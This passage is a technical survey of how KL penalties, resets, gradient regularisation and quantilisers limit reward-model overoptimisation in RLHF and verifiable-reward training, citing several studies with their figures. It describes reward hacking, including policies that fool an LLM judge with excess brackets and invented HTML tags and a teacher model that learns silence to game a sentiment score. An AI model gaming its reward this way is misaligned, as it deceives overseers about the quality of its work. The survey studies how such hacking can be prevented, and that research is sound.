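R is the gain in gold reward, and a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. (Gao and colleagues write β for b, but their β is unrelated to the penalty strength.) R peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

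In the earlier Gaussian calculation, true reward rose in proportion to d, so b would be zero. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise alone can't make gold reward fall. Gold reward did fall in their runs, so the errors must have had some other structure. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

In reinforcement learning, larger reward models gave a smaller b but hardly changed a. Even a modest change in b moves the peak a long way. If a is 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it performed better to begin with, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

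The curve for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to win rates judged by GPT-4, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. A correction for answer length changed the win rate at a given divergence but didn't eliminate the overoptimisation.

### The first test of the penalty

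Gao and colleagues trained their 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO at several penalty strengths, against a reward model of the same size. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence from the reference policy. A penalised run followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but settled at a lower divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping.

The penalty raised the estimated reward at a given divergence, as expected in theory, because the tilted policy has the highest estimated reward of any policy at the same divergence. But gold reward didn't measurably improve, so the extra estimated reward was error. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

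They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so even their unpenalised runs were constrained. They therefore tested whether a penalty for moving away from the original model adds anything to that limit.

Their comparison of methods also reveals a weakness in judging runs at equal KL. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach similar gold rewards, partly because a policy can change its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. A penalty that suppresses such changes raises the gold reward at a given KL without improving the policy's answers. Comparing the highest gold reward each run reaches is therefore more informative.

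Because the gold model supplies the training labels, this design can detect only failures to learn that model's judgments. The data contain no disagreement among human raters, and if the gold model overrates flattery, flattery counts as quality in the results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Sweeps of β in 2026

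Ono and colleagues, who developed SignCert-PO, also tuned the KL penalty for the ordinary method, Dr.GRPO. On the TL;DR summarisation task with Pythia 1B, they tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 and selected 0.01. With that penalty, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 15.7 per cent to a peak of 55.8, then fell to 21.0 by the end of training. One of the final summaries is a string of fragments separated by slashes, with several phrases repeated.

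So the penalty failed even as a form of early stopping. Ono and colleagues chose β by gold win rate, which suggests that no other value in the grid ended with a much higher one. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but also limited what it could learn. However, the grid jumps from 0.01 to 0.1, and a value in between might have worked better.

Comparing each method at its best point in training also shrinks SignCert-PO's lead, from 39 percentage points at the end of training to about 6 (62.1 against 55.8). Most of its advantage in this test is that it doesn't collapse. It still needs some KL penalty to avoid collapse, since gold reward collapsed with both methods at β = 0.001.

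A second paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), reports a very different result for nearly the same baseline. Its experiments used the same task, base model and gold reward model, and also a variant of GRPO with a tuned KL penalty. The baseline's win rate was 62.2 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent in Ono and colleagues' paper. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, the win rates were 82.5 and 66.9 per cent respectively. The starting policies were within about 2 points of each other, and the papers share three authors.

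For Pythia 1B, this gap between two versions of the baseline is larger than SignCert-PO's lead over Dr.GRPO. Training length, stopping point and reward model quality can evidently matter more than the choice of regulariser. Unequal tuning also makes the methods harder to compare. Ono and colleagues tried six settings of SignCert-PO's own parameter but didn't sweep β for their larger models, using 0.005 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.01 for Qwen2.5 3B.

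Improving the reward estimates had a much larger effect than any β in the grid. Dr.GRPO's final win rate on Pythia 1B was 63.3 per cent with five times as many comparisons to train the reward model and β retuned. Retraining the reward model on the current policy's answers after every 100,000 samples gave 57.6 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gains are about 40 points.

Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a benefit from retraining. Suppose a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, and a and b stay the same. The total gain is then k · R(d/k), or

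d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which is b · d · log k more than with a single reward model. The gain comes entirely from the term with b, so retraining in this way does nothing about ordinary noise, which affects a.

Ono and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the gold model by having two other language models judge the same Pythia 1B policies. SignCert-PO's win rate was 60.0 per cent under the original gold model, 78.5 under GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7 under Gemma-3-27B. Dr.GRPO's win rates were 21.0, 28.6 and 13.3. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than any particular win rate, since SignCert-PO scored higher under all three judges but the rates themselves varied widely.

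### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference becomes less relevant as training continues, so some developers replace it with the current policy at regular intervals. In theory, these resets are equivalent to weakening the penalty. The optimal policy after the first stage is proportional to π0 · exp(r̂/β). Using that policy as the reference for a second stage gives π0 · exp(2r̂/β), and after i stages the policy is the same as if the original reference had been kept and the penalty strength lowered from β to β/i.

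The equivalence did not hold in practice. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with resets and with a range of fixed penalties β. The run with resets reached a higher gold reward than any run with a fixed β, including those with weak penalties. The table gives win rates for four models.

| Model | Before training | DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
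| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets helped by 8 to 16 points with three of the models and not at all with the fourth. Since resets and a weaker penalty would be equivalent under exact optimisation, the gain must come from the path training takes through the space of policies. Ackermann and colleagues explain it through the gradient of the estimated reward with respect to the model's parameters, which grew sharply after each reset and shrank only once the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the answers the policy was then giving.

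For this reason, Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward stops rising, so resets require more training. Resets didn't help DPO much. With Pythia 1B, for example, its win rate was 45.5 per cent with resets and 45.9 per cent without. They suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Penalising the gradient instead of the distance

Gradient regularisation is meant to produce the same effect directly. It replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, so training favours flat regions, where small changes to the model hardly affect the estimated reward.

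The argument for expecting more accurate reward estimates in flat regions assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards. Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but their estimated rewards differ by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the better answer at most 62 per cent of the time, while the reward model predicts 88 per cent for the answer it scores higher. By a standard inequality, this raises the reward model's average loss on the pair by at least 2 · (0.88 − 0.62)², or about 0.13. A policy in a flat region produces fewer such pairs.

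Ackermann and colleagues prove this for normally distributed policies over continuous actions, not for language models. They also acknowledge that the method can favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. The shared errors described in the previous section are a likely example. If a reward model overrates every long answer by the same amount, small changes among long answers don't affect the score, so the gradient doesn't reflect the error.

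They compared the methods on AlpacaFarm with Qwen2.5 models. They tuned the strength of each regulariser and stopped each run early according to its win rate on training prompts. The table gives win rates on test prompts, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Model | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 17.4 | 18.5 |
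| 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 49.2 | 59.2 |

Unlike Gao and colleagues' experiment, this one suggests that a KL penalty can do more than early stopping does. The penalty added 4 to 9 points over unregularised runs that also used early stopping.

Part of that gain could be a version of the optimiser's curse. The run without regularisation had no regularisation strength to tune, while the result for every other method was the best of several attempts. In Ono and colleagues' AlpacaFarm runs, Dr.GRPO's final win rate had an SD of 4 to 5 points across seeds. With that much variation, choosing the best of four equally good settings would add 4 to 5 points by luck. The 1.5B figures are averages over three full repetitions, so luck is a weaker explanation there. GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences used to train the reward model, so any bias it has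 would count as quality.

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by less than 2 points on the two smaller models and by 6.4 on the largest. In repeated runs of the 1.5B model, the advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate. In the mathematics runs, gradient regularisation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

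### Is the coded penalty the intended one?

Two runs with the same β can have different penalties. The KL divergence is an average over all possible answers, so training code has to estimate it from sampled answers, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient.

Consider a single choice sampled from the current policy, with w = π(y)/π0(y) as before, so that the average of log w is the KL divergence. The usual form of PPO for language models subtracts β · log w from the reward, which gives the right gradient on average. Suppose a programmer instead adds β · log w to the training loss and differentiates it. The gradient for each sampled answer is then β · ∇log π(y), and its average is

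β · Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = β · Σ ∇π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. On average, this code applies no penalty at all.

The original GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss, 1/w − 1 + log w. This also averages to the KL divergence, since 1/w averages to 1 under π. But its gradient, (1 − 1/w) · ∇log π(y), averages to −Σ π0(y) · ∇log π(y). This is the gradient of forward KL, KL(π0‖π), which averages under the reference policy.

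The two divergences have very different effects on rare exploits. Suppose, as before, that an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and scores 1, while all other answers score 0. At β = 0.22, the KL penalty keeps the exploit to about one answer in 10,000. Under forward KL, giving the exploit a probability q adds only about −β · log(1 − q) to the penalty, so the objective is highest at q = 1 − β, or 78 per cent. The forward penalty mostly discourages making common answers very unlikely, and does little to stop rare ones from becoming likely. Gradient training might never sample such a rare exploit, but the cap on harm from an earlier section does not apply under forward KL.

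For the three summaries, the highest true reward under the KL penalty is 0.60, at a β of 0.56. With the same β, the forward penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.68, for a true reward of 0.50. Code can get the intended gradient by using half the square of log w in the loss, because the gradient of that term is log w · ∇log π(y). Reusing the same samples for several updates still introduces error, because the policy has changed since it produced them.

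### Why reasoning runs dropped the penalty

Developers train many reasoning models on problems where a rule checks the final answer against the correct one. Ackermann and colleagues name GLM-4.5 and Olmo among recent models trained without a KL penalty, and Kimi among those that kept it for stability. If the rule is exact, there is no reward error, so weakening the penalty always raises the true reward of the tilted policy. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every answer.

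At the exact optimum, a small penalty would do little harm. If the reference policy solves a problem with probability p and a correct answer scores 1, the tilted policy solves it at least half the time as long as β is no more than 1/log((1 − p)/p). That threshold is 0.22 for p = 0.01 and still 0.07 for p = 1 in a million. But real training doesn't go straight to the optimum, and the penalty can slow it down by discouraging changes in wording as well as reasoning.

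Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with two kinds of reward. One was a rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other was a 1-to-5 score from a small language model, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, which was given the correct answer and the trained model's response. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Reward and model | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
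|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a rule supplied the reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy, clearly for the smaller model and negligibly for the larger one. With the fallible judge, the penalty raised accuracy for both, as one would expect if its value depends on reward error. The smaller model's gain of 3.5 points is about the size of the variation between seeds. The larger model's gain of 53.6 points comes from a single pair of runs, and much of it arises because the run without the penalty collapsed. Stopping that run before its first update would have kept accuracy at 37.5 per cent, so the penalty's advantage over the run's best checkpoint was at most 18 points.

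Gradient regularisation also improved accuracy when a rule gave the reward, even though the rule checks correctness reliably. On GSM8K, unregularised training concentrated too much on the easier reward for formatting. On MATH, a set of harder problems, a 1.5B model solved 57.6 per cent with gradient regularisation and 54.8 per cent without. In the unregularised run, accuracy after the first 250 steps kept improving on the easiest fifth of the problems but fell on the rest.

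Ackermann and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, but none of the scores were wrong, so the fault lies in how training balances problems or generalises to new ones. A regulariser can therefore improve a training run without protecting against reward errors, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that such errors were the problem.

### Noise from a wrong grader

Even a simple checker can be wrong, but its mistakes are often less dangerous than those of a learned reward model. Suppose a grader accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones, at random and independently each time. Wrong answers then score 0.1 on average and right answers 0.8, so the ranking is still correct, and repeated sampling averages out the noise. However, the difference between right and wrong has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so a β of 0.07 now holds the policy to the reference as strongly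 as a β of 0.1 would with an exact grader. For noise of this kind, keeping the same balance between reward and closeness to the reference requires a lower β.

Sampling can't average out a mistake the grader makes every time it scores the same answer. But with a pass-or-fail score, a wrong answer that passes can score no higher than a right one, and the tilted policy keeps the reference's ratio between answers with equal scores. If the reference gives right answers with probability 0.3 and wrong answers that pass with probability 0.001, accuracy approaches 99.7 per cent as β falls to zero. If those probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, as on a hard problem, accuracy reaches only 9 per cent, though it starts at 0.1 per cent.

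So on a single problem, the tilted policy can be less accurate than the reference only if the rule rejects some correct answers, however many wrong ones it accepts. Suppose 60 per cent of the reference's answers are right, but the rule accepts only a sixth of those because the rest use an unusual format. If it also accepts wrong answers that make up 10 per cent of the total, accuracy falls from 60 to 50 per cent as β approaches zero. Fixing the rule would help more than a KL penalty, which at best keeps accuracy near the original 60 per cent.

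A judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 can give a fooling answer 5 and a correct one 4, so a tie no longer protects the correct answer. If their reference probabilities are 0.001 and 0.3, the two become equally likely at β = 0.175, and the fooling answer is more likely at any lower β. The danger is then the same as with a learned reward model that badly overrates a few answers. In Ackermann and colleagues' unregularised runs, the policy learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which it could use on every problem.

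## How strong the pull should be, and toward which policy

In those training runs, developers mostly chose β by trying several values and measuring the results with a trusted judge. Knowing something about the noise, and about how the reference policy's probabilities relate to quality, can narrow the range of values to try.

### When the reference acts as a prior

A reference policy carries information about quality if it tends to give better answers more often. Suppose that, before anyone scores an answer, its expected true reward is

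m(y) = c · log π0(y) + constant,

with a prior variance of τ² around that value, and that the score adds normal noise with variance σ². The Bayesian correction then ranks answers by r̂(y) + (σ²/τ²) · m(y), which is the same as ranking them by

r̂(y) + (cσ²/τ²) · log π0(y).

Under the tilted policy, the log-probability of an answer is log π0(y) + r̂(y)/β − log Z. Multiplying by β and dropping the constant gives r̂(y) + β · log π0(y). The two rankings agree when

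β = cσ²/τ².

With c = 0.5 and τ = 1, the matching β is 0.5 when the noise SD, σ, is 1, and 2 when σ is 2. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, and the rarer one scores 2 points higher. The common answer's prior mean is higher by 0.5 · log 10, or 1.15. The rarer answer's corrected estimate is still 0.42 higher than the common answer's at σ = 1, but 0.52 lower at σ = 2.

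The most likely answer under the tilted policy is the one with the best corrected estimate, but sampling from the policy can also return worse answers. Between these two answers, sampling picks the worse one 15 per cent of the time at σ = 1 and 21 per cent at σ = 2. To get the highest expected true reward, one should add β · log π0(y) to each score and take the top answer.

If the reference is uniform, log π0(y) is the same for every answer and the added term has no effect. If c is zero, the matching β is also zero. On a hard problem where the usual answer is a common mistake, c can be negative, and the correction favours answers that the reference rarely gives. The noise also differs between prompts, so a single β for a whole training run is a compromise.

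The linear formula is doubtful for long answers. In Banerjee and colleagues' data, reference probabilities for one prompt varied by a factor of about e^56. With a c of 0.5, the prior means would differ by about 28 points, which is absurd if τ is 1. Most of the variation in probability presumably comes from length and wording, so c must be far smaller for whole answers than for a choice among a few actions, and the matching β must be smaller too.

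### The price of the pull when the reward is exact

If a checker never makes a mistake, it is easy to calculate how much the pull limits accuracy. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so the tilted policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β)/Z and that of every wrong answer by 1/Z. The odds of success therefore grow by a factor of exp(1/β), and the log-odds rise by 1/β. For a reference policy with a pass rate of 10 per cent, setting β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.39, from 1/9 to 0.82, which raises the pass rate to about 45 per cent.

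| Reference's pass rate (%) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 12.9 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 45.1 | 94.3 | >99.9 |
| 50 | 73.1 | 88.1 | 99.3 | >99.9 |

A β of 0.2 allows most of the possible gain on a problem that the reference solves one time in ten, but rules out most of it on one that the reference solves one time in a thousand. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, suggests choosing a target pass rate instead of β. The log-odds formula then gives β as 1 divided by the difference between the target's log-odds and the reference's. A target of 90 per cent requires a β of 0.23 if the reference's pass rate is 10 per cent, and 0.11 if it is 0.1 per cent.

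Dymetman also gives a reason to keep a small penalty when the checker is exact. Without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as a policy that gives many. As β goes to zero, the tilted policy approaches the reference restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. This limit has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of any policy that is always correct.

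A trained network may be unable to reach that policy, and a very small β then favours accuracy over variety. In Dymetman's example with five possible answers, three are correct and have reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. One policy keeps these proportions and is right 93 per cent of the time, while another is right 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer in 88 per cent of cases. The penalised objective prefers the second policy once β falls below about 0.064. Dymetman suggests that this explains why reasoning models often become more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts.

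Two features of real training change the effective strength of the pull. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that the gains in log-odds add up if training resets the reference after every update. With β = 0.5, a pass rate of 10 per cent would rise to 45, then 86, then 98 per cent. GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group of answers. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO's pass rate converges to a fixed point that depends on β and the reference's pass rate, and is always higher than the reference's pass rate. When about half the answers are right, the standard deviation is about 0.5, so the division doubles the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Starting from 10 per cent and ending at 45 then takes a β of about 1, not 0.5.

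Bhatnagar compared the log-odds formula with a public image model trained by a variant of GRPO with a small KL penalty. Over 398 prompts, the log-odds of a correct image rose by 1.80 on average, but sampling noise could not explain 69 per cent of the variation between prompts. Prompts on which the original model was weak gained more than they would have if every prompt had shifted equally. The fixed-point formula fitted even worse. Training had stopped before reaching its optimum, and the reward was not strictly pass or fail, so Bhatnagar doesn't use the shift to estimate β.

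The image model trained with the penalty was correct for 68.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 58.1 per cent for a version trained without it. Bhatnagar cautions that the two runs may differ in other ways, such as training length.

### Choosing q from a bound on the average error

When the scores contain errors, their accuracy on ordinary answers can determine how strongly to optimise. Suppose that the size of the reward error, |ε|, averages at most k under the reference policy. The quantiliser's guarantee then takes a simpler form:

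E[r] ≥ E[r̂] − k/q,

with both expectations under the quantiliser. Lowering q raises the first term on the right but also raises the possible error.

If the reference's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the quantiliser's average score is 1 − q/2. The guarantee is then highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guaranteed true reward is 0.8. For the best q to halve, the scores must be four times as accurate.

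A developer can estimate k by obtaining trusted rewards for a random sample of the reference's answers, but has to allow for chance variation in the sample. If the average error in the sample is 0.02, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such variation, k is below 0.075 with 95 per cent confidence for a sample of 500 answers and below 0.026 for a sample of 50,000. The corresponding values of q are 0.39 and 0.23.

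A more detailed version uses a model that predicts a probability distribution for each answer's reward. The model's average log loss on held-out answers replaces k, and under the new policy that loss can grow by at most the same factor of 1/q. The chooser then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over all reward functions within that limit. The chosen policy is often a quantiliser, but it gives less probability to the top-scoring answers if their predicted rewards are too uncertain.

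Both versions need the trusted rewards to be correct. If raters can be deceived and also supply the validation labels, k does not account for the deception. The choice of reference also matters. Under a uniform distribution over all possible plans, almost every plan is useless, so finding a good one requires a very small q and therefore an extremely accurate score. A reference that resembles human behaviour needs much less optimisation.

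A planner can in principle keep the cap on a whole plan by sampling each step from the exact conditional probabilities of the whole-plan quantiliser, but a practical planner will only have approximations of them. It is also tempting to lower q a little whenever more reward is available, since each small reduction looks harmless. Tying q to a measured error makes such reductions harder to justify, but the bound still assumes the worst pattern of errors.

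### A temperature rule for planners

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) derives a similar rule for the chi-squared penalty and tests it on simulated robots. At each step, the planner samples 256 action sequences around the plan of a policy trained by imitation. It scores them with a reward model trained on preferences, then executes the first action of their weighted average. One version uses exponential weights, as in the tilted policy, and another uses the weights that are optimal under a chi-squared penalty. In both, a temperature λ has the same role as β.

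Let s be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and let σ be the standard deviation of the reward error over the planner's proposals. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the true gain is at least the estimated gain minus σ · s. Write g(s) for the largest estimated gain possible at distance s. The chi-squared policy maximises g(s) − λs²/2, so the slope of g at its solution is λs. The guaranteed gain, g(s) − σs, is highest where that slope equals σ. The best temperature therefore satisfies

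λ · √χ² = σ,

which the planner can check from its own weights.

By the same argument, no policy can raise the estimated reward by more than s times the standard deviation of the scores. If σ is at least that large, no amount of search guarantees a gain, and the planner should keep the reference policy.

For the three summaries, σ is 0.45 and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.67, so some search is worthwhile. The rule sets λ to 0.29 and gives B and C probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. The resulting policy has a guaranteed true reward of 0.66 and an actual true reward of 0.75. The best λ would give 0.80, and the reference policy gives 0.35.

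σ is hard to estimate. Disagreement within an ensemble underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because models trained on the same labels share mistakes. Bakshi and Bose instead rank 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals by true reward and count how often the reward model agrees. If it agrees on a share a of the pairs, they estimate its correlation with true reward as ρ = sin(π(a − ½)), where π is the number 3.14, and set σ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. An agreement of 75 per cent gives a ρ of 0.71, and they stop the search if agreement is 50 per cent or less. A reward model with no skill still has a 46 per cent chance of passing this check by agreeing on at least 51 of the 100 pairs. Replacing a with its lower confidence bound reduces this risk but lowers the reward somewhat.

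The table gives the average true return over whole episodes. Two tasks use simulated walkers, and in the other two, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate. "Hard search" means λ = 0.01.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate-slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
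| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Hard search, exponential weights | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search against a learned reward did worse than the cloned policy on every task in the table. Replacing exponential weights with chi-squared ones made little difference at a fixed temperature. The calibrated rule prevented most of the damage, but largely by searching less, and with human labels it did no searching at all. The cloned policy alone had a higher average return than the calibrated rule in four of the five columns, although the difference on HalfCheetah is within the noise. These results support using the rule as a safeguard more than as a way to increase reward.

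Ordinary checks of the reward model would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on human labels for the drawer task ranked 97 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, yet the drawer never opened in 20 runs under hard search. The labeller had been unable to tell 55 of the 300 training pairs apart, and the planner relied on ranking such close pairs correctly. The reward model's error has to be small among the options that the optimiser compares.

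When the person whose labels had trained the reward model also did the calibration by ranking the 100 pairs, the rule gave the model too much weight and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 with a second person's rankings, and also with the first person's after a correction for the many pairs that person had called ties. More informative labels helped more than any rule for λ. Collecting half of the 500 labels on the planner's own trajectories raised the return of hard search on the drawer from 504 to 834, and to 975 with a cautious ensemble.

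### When the reference is a learned imitator

All these rules assume that the reference policy behaves well. In RLHF, however, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and it may give some probability to things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a small KL divergence from such a model can therefore be a poor safeguard.

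A small KL divergence from an imitator of a trusted person does not guarantee a small divergence from the person, even when the imitator is well trained. Suppose the person never takes some action X, while the imitator and the optimised policy both take it one time in 10,000. The divergence of the optimised policy from the imitator is zero, and the divergence of the person's behaviour from the imitator, which imitation training makes small, is only 0.0001 nats. But the divergence of the optimised policy from the person's behaviour is infinite.

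An optimiser can also make X much more common while adding little KL divergence, unless the imitator assigns X a very low probability. An imitator that reasons carefully can't assign X such a low probability in an unfamiliar situation, because it has too little evidence about what the person would do there.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised Bayesian imitator that gives every computable policy a prior weight of 2^−n, where n is the length of its program in bits. For any program that predicts human behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs and then pursues high reward. Both fit the data equally well before the event, so if the extra instructions take L bits, the longer programs keep at least a share 2^−L of the total weight. Switching to the reward-seeking policy after the event therefore adds at most L · log 2 nats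 to the KL divergence from the imitator, or 21 nats for 30 extra bits, however long the policy then continues.

More training data hardly helps. The event has to be new, so with more data it may take a longer program to describe. But the length of the shortest program that describes an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues conclude that only a tight limit on total divergence would prevent the switch. They don't recommend replacing divergence with total variation distance, which adds up absolute changes in probability. Under a limit on that distance, only the actions that maximise the estimated reward gain probability, even if the reference is perfect.

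Their experiment tests part of this argument. A language model played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the reference policy. Training limited the total KL divergence per conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Much of the allowed divergence was used at the start of the conversation, after which silence was the predictable continuation and added little divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same, but less consistently.

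GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 85 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent even though the divergence per token was lower, so developers who monitor only the average divergence per token would miss it.

Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations, equivalent to 10 nats, would contain such a silent teacher. They infer that the policy was further from human behaviour than from the imitator, but did not measure this. Blank turns may be less rare in Mixtral's training text than they assume. The experiment also doesn't test the link between high reward and short programs, since silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its reward.

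A reader's comment under *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, suggests applying the penalty at several scales, for example to summaries of the text as well as to its tokens, because a strange policy might stand out in summary. But a summary depends only on the text, so the divergence between the two policies' summaries can't exceed the divergence between their texts. To help, the extra penalty would need a larger weight or a separate, better model of how human behaviour looks in summary.

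Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of models plausible given the data and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models give actions A, B and X probabilities of (0.70, 0.29, 0.01), (0.60, 0.399, 0.001) and (0.65, 0.35, 0). The imitator gives A 0.60, B 0.29 and X zero. With the remaining probability of 0.11, it asks a person for help.

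If the set contains the true model of the person, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Using this imitator as the reference instead of the person's own policy therefore can't lower the ratio π(y)/π0(y) or the KL divergence. This means any limit on divergence from the imitator also holds for divergence from the person, and a policy with a finite divergence from the imitator never takes an action the person would never take.

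The protection requires frequent requests for help when the models disagree, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the probability of asking falls to zero over time. They know of no practical way to compute the imitator for a language model. An ensemble could stand in for the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because every member might assign probability to the same action that the person would never take.
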